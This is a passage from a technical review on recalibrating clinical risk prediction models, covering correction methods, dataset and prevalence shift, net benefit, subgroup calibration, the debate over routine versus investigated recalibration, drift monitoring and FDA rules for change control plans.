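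In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) show that the ECE can mislead badly. Of the 21 kinds of classifier they compared, the one that ranked best on a measure derived from the ECE simply gives everybody the average risk. They then applied five corrections. Beta calibration lowered the log loss in 67.1% of cases and Platt scaling in 49.8%, with average reductions of 13.7% and 9.75%. On average, isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 3.74% but slightly raised the log loss, probably because of the blocks with a risk of exactly 0 or 1. In *Beyond ECE*, 3 of 15 datasets had risky overconfidence after Platt scaling, compared with 11 after isotonic regression.

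Venn–Abers prediction, which fits isotonic regression twice for each new patient, reduced log loss the most on average, by 14.17%. It also had fewer extreme failures than the other corrections. It is therefore an alternative for analysts who want the flexibility of isotonic regression without predicted risks of exactly zero.

The strongest models in this study rarely improved with any correction. This may be partly because Manokhin and Grønhaug took the cases used to fit the corrections out of the training data, so each corrected model had learned from fewer cases than its uncorrected version. A hospital that corrects a finished network does not lose training cases this way.

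### Corrections under dataset shift

All these benchmarks fit and test corrections on cases from the same dataset. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) examined how corrections perform when the images change. They trained 420 image classifiers on eight tasks, four of them medical: mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides. Each task had test images from elsewhere, such as another scanner or hospital.

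The researchers fitted temperature scaling, isotonic regression, a combination of the two, and a method designed for dataset shift, all on images from the original setting. They also fitted a second version of each after adding unrelated photographs of textures, such as fabric. They labeled each texture photograph with equal probabilities for all classes, to teach the correction to be less confident about unfamiliar images.

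Adding the textures improved calibration on the shifted images. When the researchers compared corrections that all used textures, or all did not, they found no significant difference, so isotonic regression was not reliably better or worse than temperature scaling. Temperature scaling with textures was the most consistent across tasks, and the combined method tended to lower accuracy. The textures often worsened calibration on images from the original setting, and they also did harm when the researchers averaged several networks.

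The choice of correction may still matter in other settings. Six of the eight tasks had between 4 and 345 classes, and none of the corrections used outcomes from the new setting, from which a flexible correction could learn a local error. The texture method also needs care when an outcome is rare. In a two-class problem, each texture photograph counts as half an event, so adding 100 of them to 1,000 patients with a 2% event rate would add 50 artificial events to the 20 real ones.

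Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, used a simulation to measure calibration against each patient's true risk, which is unknown in real data. The study compared three tabular foundation models with a logistic regression designed for small samples. Tabular foundation models are large networks that learn from millions of simulated tables and then predict from a hospital's own table without further training. Ebrahim then corrected each model on 100 or 500 local patients with an intercept, with an intercept and slope (Platt scaling on the log-odds), or with isotonic regression.

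After Platt scaling on 500 patients, the foundation models and the logistic regression were equally well calibrated, within margins Ebrahim had set in advance. The 500 patients included about 15, 50 or 150 events, depending on the event rate. Isotonic regression was the worst correction at both sample sizes. Most of the error probably came from overfitting, which adjusting the slope corrects well, so the simulation did little to test isotonic regression where it is strongest.

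Whether Platt scaling helped depended on the model's initial calibration error. The errors below are average gaps between predicted and actual risk, estimated from a smooth curve.

| Situation | Local patients | Error before | Error after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: 10% event rate, foundation model given 500 patients | 100 | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Simulation: 3% event rate, logistic regression built on 200 patients | 500 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
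| Stroke: death or dependency in 80% of patients at the original sites, 55% elsewhere | 500 | 0.20–0.22 | 0.014–0.023 |
| Sepsis: death in 4.9% of the original patients, 19% of the new ones | 500 | 0.12–0.14 | 0.025–0.033 |

When models were developed on 3,000 patients from the same population, correcting them on 500 more raised the error of most by 0.004 to 0.011. Ebrahim therefore recommends Platt scaling on at least 500 local patients when the development sample was small or the population differs, but not when a large development sample came from the same population. The stroke and sepsis errors were mainly in the overall level of predicted risk. Intercepts calculated from the two prevalences alone are −1.19 for stroke and 1.52 for sepsis, close to the models' median intercepts, which ranged from −1.1 to −1.5 for stroke and from 1.2 to 1.5 for sepsis.

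Correcting the intercept was also nearly enough for a kidney-injury model. Hourani, Jakubowska and Małyszko (2026), in *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time*, built a boosted-tree model that predicts kidney injury in intensive care within the next day. At seven hospitals in the north-eastern United States, its calibration intercept was 0.361 and its slope 1.038, so it underestimated the odds of injury by a nearly constant factor. Platt scaling brought the intercept to 0.057, the slope to 1.004 and the ECE from 0.030 to 0.008. Because the slope was already close to 1, the slope parameter in Platt scaling had almost nothing to correct. About 30 events would be enough to distinguish an intercept of 0.36 from zero.

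The same study shows why re-anchoring can go wrong. Kidney injury followed 11.9% of predictions in the development data and 17.1% among later patients at one of the original hospitals. If the whole rise were a prevalence shift, the intercept for the later patients would be 0.42, but it was 0.074. These patients were probably sicker in ways the model already accounted for, as happens when a model's inputs include the causes of the outcome. Re-anchoring would have raised a predicted 10% to 14.5%, when the right figure was about 10.7%.

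### When there are no local outcomes

A hospital that has just installed a model may know how common the disease is locally but not have outcomes linked to the model's scores. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski et al., 2023) proposes a correction for this case using the developers' validation patients. The analyst weights each patient by the local frequency of that patient's class divided by its frequency in the validation data, then fits a temperature and an intercept to the weighted data.

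Suppose 200 of 1,000 validation patients have the disease, while the local prevalence is 5%. Patients with the disease get a weight of 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, and the others get 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. The weighted group is then equivalent to 50 patients with the disease and 950 without it. Unlike re-anchoring, this method does not require a calibrated model, because the fit also removes errors from training. The same weights would also work in isotonic regression, which can average weighted outcomes.

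Godau and colleagues tested the method on 30 medical imaging tasks. They started from balanced classes and made the most common class up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Temperature scaling alone was not enough because it has no intercept. The weighted correction kept the calibration error close to zero throughout, even when the researchers slightly altered the prevalences to imitate a poor estimate. It also reduced the average cost of wrong decisions by 25% compared with no recalibration.

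The researchers created the shift by resampling images from the same datasets, so patients with a disease looked the same before and after. The method requires this, so they advise checking that the disease causes the findings in the image, and then validating the corrected model on real local data. Of 53 published studies that used the same data, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

*ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) offers re-anchoring to outside hospitals. Before the laboratory result arrives, its boosted-tree models estimate whether an infection will respond to a given antibiotic. A hospital enters its own resistance rate, which it can take from its antibiogram (a regular summary of laboratory results), and the program shifts every prediction to match.

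In one test, they resampled the data to create different resistance rates. At a rate of 40%, re-anchoring cut the median ECE from 0.20 to 0.06. As in the imaging study, resampling guaranteed that only the prevalence changed. The gain was smaller in the more realistic test, which left out each of the four hospital systems in turn.

| Test at a hospital system left out of training | Mean ECE before | Mean ECE after | Cases improved |
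|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 combinations of model and site | 0.044 | 0.033 | 15 of 20 |
| The 5 whose resistance rate differed from training by at least 3 points | 0.061 | 0.037 | 4 of 5 |

Even these figures may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers used the actual resistance rate among the test patients, whereas a hospital would have to rely on last year's antibiogram.

### Choosing a correction without using the test set

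Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues fitted isotonic regression and beta calibration on validation data. For each model, they then compared both with the uncorrected predictions on the test set, chose the option with the lowest ECE, and reported that ECE. They acknowledge that this makes their calibration results too optimistic.

The same bias affects a network chosen by its validation score. If three corrections all have a true ECE of 0.020 and each estimate has an independent random error of about 0.005, the lowest estimate will average about 0.016. The bias in their study is probably small, since the test sets had between 1,702 and 33,363 observations, but a hospital with 50 events could be badly misled. Choosing by ECE also favors isotonic regression.

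The correct procedure keeps the test patients out of every decision.

1. Set aside whole patients, not individual records, as the test set.
2. Cross-fit every candidate correction on the remaining patients, and include the uncorrected predictions as a candidate.
3. Compare the candidates on these out-of-fold predictions by Brier score or log loss, and look at their calibration curves.
4. If a simpler correction is about as good as the best one, within the variation between folds, choose the simpler one.
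5. Refit the chosen correction on all the patients outside the test set.
6. Evaluate it once on the test patients, and report that result whatever it is.

A significance test is a weak substitute for this comparison. Ebrahim tried a rule that applies Platt scaling when one test detects miscalibration and raises a warning if another test still detects it afterwards. The warnings were correct 86% to 88% of the time, but only about half of the models corrected without a warning were adequately calibrated.

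### A decision table

The event counts below are for the patients used for fitting. They are rough limits based on these studies and the standard errors given earlier, and no study has tested them as cut-offs.

| Local outcomes | Shape of the error | Correction to try first |
|---|---|---|
| None, but the hospital knows its prevalence; diagnostic model | Unknown | Re-anchoring if the model was calibrated on the developers' test patients, otherwise the weighted correction |
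| None; prognostic model | Unknown | Repair training errors on the validation split, and collect local outcomes before changing anything else |
| Fewer than about 20 events | Small or unclear | No local correction |
| Fewer than about 20 events | Level wrong by a factor of two or more | Intercept only, moved part of the way |
| About 20 to 50 events | Level wrong | Intercept only |
| About 50 to 200 events | Level and spread wrong | Platt scaling on the log-odds |
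| More than about 200 events, with many at high risks | One end of the curve bends away | Beta calibration |
| Several hundred events or more, including at least 50 among the highest scores | Irregular, but always rising | Isotonic regression or Venn–Abers prediction, if it beats Platt scaling on out-of-fold predictions |
| Any number | Observed risk clearly falls as the score rises | None of these; find the cause or retrain the model |

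## Deciding whether to use the recalibrated model

A recalibrated model can have a better Brier score than the original and still lead to bad decisions. Its predicted risks may be wrong near the treatment threshold or for one kind of patient, and the local outcome data used to recalibrate it may be faulty.

### Testing on later local patients

The test patients should come from the hospital that will use the model, and from a later period than the patients used for fitting, because a random split of patients from the same period would hide any drift. For example, an analyst might fit the correction on admissions from January to September and test it on those from October to December.

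The analyst should test both the original and the corrected model on the test patients and report the results side by side, with the number of events. Corrected results alone don't show how wrong the original model was, and a large original error is a reason to look for its cause. Swaminathan and colleagues remark that recalibration solves a problem of scientific publishing, because it makes a model that looked bad look good. They also cite an evaluation method that recalibrates every model automatically, without assessing how miscalibrated it was.

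The calibration curve matters most near the treatment threshold. Suppose a hospital treats patients with a risk of 10% or more. If 40 of the 400 test patients with corrected risks close to 10% have the event, the 95% interval for their true risk runs from 7.4% to 13.3%. This rules out a true risk of 5% but not 8%.

Isotonic regression gives every patient in a block the same risk, so the whole block falls on one side of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 15% and a block contains 600 patients, 89 of whom had the event. The block's risk is 14.8%, so the hospital flags none of the patients who score in that range. With three more events, the risk would have been 15.3% and the hospital would flag all of those patients. An analyst who finds a large block this close to the threshold should tell the clinical team, who can then set the cut-off on the raw score instead.

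### Net benefit

Net benefit is the standard measure of whether a model improves decisions. It counts the patients the model flags correctly and subtracts the number it flags needlessly, multiplied by a weight that depends on the threshold t.

net benefit = (flagged patients with the event ÷ all patients) − (flagged patients without the event ÷ all patients) × t/(1 − t)

A doctor who chooses a threshold of 15% accepts a weight of 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, which means that a needless treatment counts a little more than a sixth as much as a correct one.

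In the previous section's example of 10,000 patients, sedation had raised the scores of 1,500 to 30%, although their true risk was 12%. Another 500 had a predicted risk of 60% and a true risk of 40%. At a threshold of 15%, the isotonic risks flag only those 500, of whom 200 have the event and 300 do not. The net benefit is 0.02 − 0.03 × 0.176, or 0.0147.

| Risks used | Flagged at 15% | Net benefit at 15% | Flagged at 25% | Net benefit at 25% |
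|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 2,000 | 0.0094 | 2,000 | −0.0160 |
| After Platt scaling | 2,000 | 0.0094 | 500 | 0.0100 |
| After isotonic regression | 500 | 0.0147 | 500 | 0.0100 |
| None, treat everyone | 10,000 | −0.0847 | 10,000 | −0.2293 |
| None, treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a 15% treatment threshold, the gain from isotonic regression is equivalent to correctly treating 53 more patients per 10,000 with no additional unnecessary treatments. Platt scaling provides no gain at this threshold because it leaves the 1,500 patients above it.

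At a 25% threshold, the uncorrected model does worse than treating nobody, and the two corrections are equally good. The choice of correction therefore depends on the threshold, and the hospital should choose its threshold before comparing them. If doctors use several thresholds, the analyst can plot net benefit across those thresholds in a decision curve.

Among treatment rules based on the score, treating patients exactly when the true risk at their score exceeds the threshold gives the highest net benefit. Recalibration therefore can't lower the net benefit if it gets those risks right, but it can if it is fitted on too few events, which is why the uncorrected model belongs in the table.

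### Patients with the same score and different risks

A correction that uses only the score assigns the same estimated risk to everyone with that score, so if two groups of patients share a score but have different true risks, it cannot be right for both. In this invented example, the calibration curve for all 5,000 patients lies exactly on the diagonal.

| Corrected risk | Group | Patients | Expected events | Observed events | Observed risk |
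|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A | 2,400 | 120 | 72 | 3% |
| 5% | B | 1,600 | 80 | 128 | 8% |
| 5% | Both | 4,000 | 200 | 200 | 5% |
| 20% | A | 600 | 120 | 72 | 12% |
| 20% | B | 400 | 80 | 128 | 32% |
| 20% | Both | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 20% |

The model has an ECE of zero, a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, but it predicts 240 events in group A, where 144 occur, and 160 in group B, where 256 occur. A clinic with a treatment threshold of 15% would treat 600 patients from group A whose actual risk is below 15%. A clinic with a threshold of 25% would treat nobody, although 400 patients from group B have an actual risk of 32%. Lowering the 20% prediction to 12% would be right for group A but would increase the error in group B.

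The repair needs information beyond the score. The analyst can fit a separate correction for each group or add a group term to Platt scaling. In this example, a term that raises the log-odds by about 1.1 in group B relative to group A gives risks of 2.9% and 12.5% in group A and 8.4% and 30.4% in group B. Both methods need enough events in each group.

Recalibration may add a separate term for one group, such as patients who received sedatives in the Cambridge delirium study. Sedation plausibly affects the outcome, so that term makes sense. A term for race is harder to justify. Researchers found that the Framingham model of coronary heart disease overestimated risk in Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women, and they corrected it using each group's own incidence rate and average risk factors. Swaminathan and colleagues object that changing the intercept for such a group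 is the same as adding a coefficient for race, and that the researchers never discussed why the model was wrong.

A hospital can't check the model's calibration in every group of patients. Van Calster and colleagues call correct risks for every combination of patient characteristics "utopic" and advise against aiming for them. The hospital can instead name a few groups in advance, choosing those in which a wrong risk would change care and there are enough events to show an error. In a group with 20 expected events, chance alone can easily produce anything from 12 to 29, so the check would miss even a fairly large error.

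### The case against automatic recalibration

All of this assumes that the local outcomes are the right target. Swaminathan and colleagues dispute that assumption in *Diagnostic and Prognostic Research*. They use "reflexive recalibration" to mean any mathematical adjustment that researchers make because a model is miscalibrated, without considering the cause of the miscalibration.

Swaminathan and colleagues' main example is an invented model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital A developed the model. Hospital B finds it miscalibrated and recalibrates it, but the model was miscalibrated there because the two hospitals' pathologists evaluate tumours differently. Swaminathan and colleagues work through five versions of this example. In the last column of the table, only the final row's entry is theirs, but the other entries follow from their set-up.

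| Situation | Better model for other hospitals | Better model for Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital B's pathology is unusual | Original | Recalibrated |
| Hospital A's pathology is unusual | Recalibrated | Recalibrated |
| Both approaches are common | Whichever matches the hospital's pathology | Recalibrated |
| There are three common approaches | One of three models, including a new one | Recalibrated |
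| Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's approach | Original | Original |

They conclude that using the recalibrated model without investigating would probably do harm in the situations in the top and bottom rows. In the top row, the harm falls on other hospitals that adopt the new version, while Hospital B is better off with it as long as its pathologists don't change their practice. The bottom row is the strongest objection to local recalibration, because there the correction is wrong for the hospital that supplied the data. No analysis of past patients would reveal the error, so somebody has to ask the pathologists.

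The same reasoning applies to faulty records, which the five situations don't cover. Suppose 20% of a group of patients develop delirium, but nurses record it in only 12%. A model that predicts a 20% risk for these patients is correct. Recalibration lowers the predicted risk to 12%, and with a threshold of 15% the patients no longer receive preventive care. Later checks would show the model to be perfectly calibrated, because they would rely on the same records.

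Recalibration can hide poor care. Suppose a model predicts that 4% of surgical patients will get an infection, but 8% do because the hospital's hygiene is poor. The recalibrated risk of 8% is accurate, and a patient deciding whether to have the operation there should be told it. But recalibration also lowers the ratio of observed to expected infections from 2.0 to 1.0, so the hospital loses its warning that something is wrong. It can avoid this by keeping the original predictions as a benchmark and using the recalibrated ones for individual patients.

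A model in use also changes the outcomes used for later recalibration. Suppose an alert fires for 100 patients with a risk of 20%, and the treatment that follows halves their risk. Ten of them have the event, so recalibration would give such patients a risk of 10%. If the alert threshold is 15%, the alert and the treatment then stop, and the event rate returns to 20%. This effect doesn't occur in outcomes from a trial period in which the model runs but staff don't see its predictions.

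Swaminathan and colleagues also argue that "local" has no clear meaning. Patients in London probably differ more from those in north-east England than from those in Paris. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, often with fewer than five beds, and a separate validation study in each would cost too much. Knowing why a model is miscalibrated helps hospitals everywhere. CHARGE-AF, a model of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), was developed on community patients and underestimated risk in stroke patients at an academic hospital, who were already at higher risk. Other hospitals that treat such patients can expect the same error without collecting new data.

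### The case for routine updating

*Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (2021) argues that every model becomes less accurate with time because populations and care keep changing, and that researchers who validate a model only once will notice too late. The commentary calls for constant monitoring of models in use. It cites nine real examples in which a model became miscalibrated because staff changed how they measured an input. It also cites the QRISK heart-disease models, which their developers update every year.

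Van Calster and colleagues likewise recommend considering an update whenever a model's predictions are poorly calibrated at a new site. Swaminathan and colleagues quote that advice as an example of what they oppose.

Swaminathan and colleagues write that they do not oppose recalibration in general, and that it helps in most of the situations they consider. They differ from advocates of routine updating on what a hospital should do while the cause of the drift is unknown. The advocates would correct the predicted risks immediately, because delay means more decisions based on risks the hospital knows are wrong. Swaminathan and colleagues would investigate first, though they admit that a hospital may lack the expertise and good data this requires.

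Cost is a weak objection to local correction for a hospital that already stores predictions and outcomes, because it can refit an intercept on existing records without a new study. A small unit that admits 300 patients a year and loses 10% of them has 30 deaths, which is about enough for the refit. Faulty outcomes are a much stronger objection, but a hospital can address it in a few days by having clinicians check a sample of records and asking whether any change in practice is coming. If neither check raises doubts, it seems better to correct the model first and investigate afterwards. Otherwise, the hospital should wait.

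### When to repeat the correction

Refitting on a fixed schedule, such as every quarter, is simple but wasteful when nothing has changed. In the simulations of *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, updating a model while the event rate stayed constant left its intercept and slope further from their ideal values than not updating it.

Other evidence favours frequent updates, provided they are simple. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* varied the interval between updates and the amount of recent data used for each. Frequent recalibration performed best and was least sensitive to both choices. The amount of data still involves a trade-off, because a short window follows changes quickly but contains few events. For a model of survival in patients hospitalised with COVID-19, *Development and validation of self-monitoring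 auto-updating prognostic models of survival* settled on a window of the most recent 2,000 patients. Tanner et al. (2024) built a similar updating pipeline for people with cystic fibrosis.

The alternative is to update only when calibration has measurably worsened. *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments* (Davis, 2019) presents a system for this that works with any kind of model. It begins with a dynamic calibration curve, which the program adjusts slightly each time it receives a patient's outcome, so recent patients influence the curve most.

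For each new patient, the program records the gap between the model's prediction and the current curve. It keeps these gaps in a window that grows while they remain stable. When the gaps in the newer part of the window are larger than those in the older part by more than chance would explain, the program reports drift and discards the older part. The remaining patients are a natural group for fitting the new correction, and in simulations most of them had arrived after the drift began.

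Miscalibration can't be confirmed until enough events have accumulated. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 6% when the true rate is 5%. Comparing the predicted and observed numbers of events requires about 140 expected events to have a 50% chance of detecting this error. With 10,000 patients a year, that takes about three months. If the rates were 0.6% and 0.5%, it would take more than two years. For rare outcomes, a hospital should also monitor the average prediction and the share of patients flagged, since neither requires outcome data. A sudden change in either doesn't prove that calibration has worsened, but it is a reason to check.

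Once drift appears, the analyst has to decide how much to change the model. In *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019) devised a test for choosing the smallest update that is good enough, balancing simplicity against accuracy. In simulations, the recommended update depended on what had changed.

| Change in the simulated patients | Update that the test usually recommended |
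|---|---|
| None | None |
| Case mix | None, or a modest recalibration |
| Outcome rate | Intercept correction |
| Relationship between inputs and outcome | Refitting the model |

The updates that the test recommended calibrated the models as well as or better than more complex updates did. For two models used in Veterans Affairs hospitals, however, the test sometimes recommended too small an update when there were few recent patients. This can leave some miscalibration uncorrected, but an analyst can repeat the test as more outcomes arrive.

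### Six models at two German hospitals

Calibration can drift without any obvious effect on decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed neural networks that predicted acute kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at a community hospital and at a specialist centre for heart disease and diabetes. The researchers trained one network per condition at each hospital on data from earlier years, calibrated all six with Platt scaling, and tested them on patients up to 2021.

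The AUROCs did not differ significantly between years. At the community hospital, the calibration curves for sepsis and delirium moved away from the diagonal at higher risks, while at the specialist centre only the sepsis curve shifted, and only slightly. The kidney-injury curves did not shift at either hospital. Neither a smaller sample nor a lower event rate made the kidney models drift, so the researchers suspect that the drift comes from how hospitals record the outcomes. Kidney injury was identified by a fixed rule based on laboratory values, whereas sepsis and delirium were identified from discharge codes, which depend on coding habits. The specialist centre had recorded much less delirium before a campaign to recognise it better, so the researchers discarded the data from before 2017. A correction fitted on those years would have reproduced the under-recording.

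Decision curves showed no significant difference in net benefit between any two years. But at the community hospital the alerts became more frequent.

| Community hospital | Patients with the condition, 2018 and 2021 | Patients who triggered an alert, 2018 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | 14.6% and 17.6% | 22.4% and 26.6% |
| Delirium | 2.2% and 2.6% | 10.8% and 15.4% |
| Sepsis | 1.7% and 1.7% | 11.9% and 17.2% |

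Sepsis was no more common in 2021 than in 2018, so nearly all the extra alerts were false. Even if the model caught every case, at most one alert in ten could have been correct in 2021, compared with one in seven in 2018.

The extra alerts barely change net benefit because the threshold is so low. The sepsis alert fired at a predicted risk of 2.67%, which gives a needless alert a weight of 0.027. The 5.3 extra alerts per 100 patients therefore lower net benefit by about 0.0015, compared with a maximum of 0.017 for catching every case with no false alarms. At that threshold, 36 needless alerts count as no worse than one missed case. The researchers picked the threshold to make the false-positive and false-negative rates as equal as possible, not on clinical grounds, so this ratio might not reflect how the nurses who answer the alerts value their time.

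The finding of stable clinical utility is limited because it comes from past records, with no staff responding to the alerts, and a non-significant difference does not prove there was no difference. The corresponding author also works for Dedalus HealthCare, a hospital software company. The study cites a sepsis model elsewhere whose alert rate more than doubled during the COVID-19 pandemic before the hospital switched it off.

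### What regulators require

A hospital that bought its model also faces a regulatory constraint. In the United States, many clinical models are medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise. As McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains, a manufacturer needs a new submission each time it significantly modifies such a device, unless the FDA has already authorised a plan for the change. A correction that turns a stated 40% into 12% changes who gets treated, so a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that the change is insignificant.

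Manufacturers can avoid repeated submissions with a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes in advance and which the FDA reviews with the device. Congress explicitly authorised the FDA to accept such plans in 2022, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. Changes that follow an authorised plan need no new submission. Like other FDA guidance, the document is not legally binding.

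In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators coordinate their rules, published its own principles, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. The document expressly allows local changes that differ between clinical sites, and both automatic and manual updates. Every change must stay within the device's original intended use and meet numerical acceptance criteria fixed beforehand, and the manufacturer must be able to block any change that fails them. Altering the plan itself will usually need a new authorisation, and some countries may not accept such plans.

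Local recalibration fits this format well, because the network's weights stay the same. A plan for it might look like this.

| Part of the plan | Possible content for local recalibration |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | Refit Platt scaling on each hospital's own patients, at most once a quarter |
| Change plan | Require at least 100 events for fitting and 100 later events for testing; accept only if the slope is between 0.8 and 1.2 and net benefit at the threshold does not fall; otherwise keep the old correction |
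| Impact assessment | Estimate how many patients would move across the threshold, overall and in named groups, and how staff will learn of the change |

Both documents address manufacturers, so a hospital that wants to recalibrate a device it has bought should first ask whether the manufacturer's plan covers local recalibration. If it doesn't, the hospital's analysts can still measure the calibration error and send the results to the manufacturer.

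The rules are still changing. The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime has been a draft since January 2025, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves. He opposes both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.
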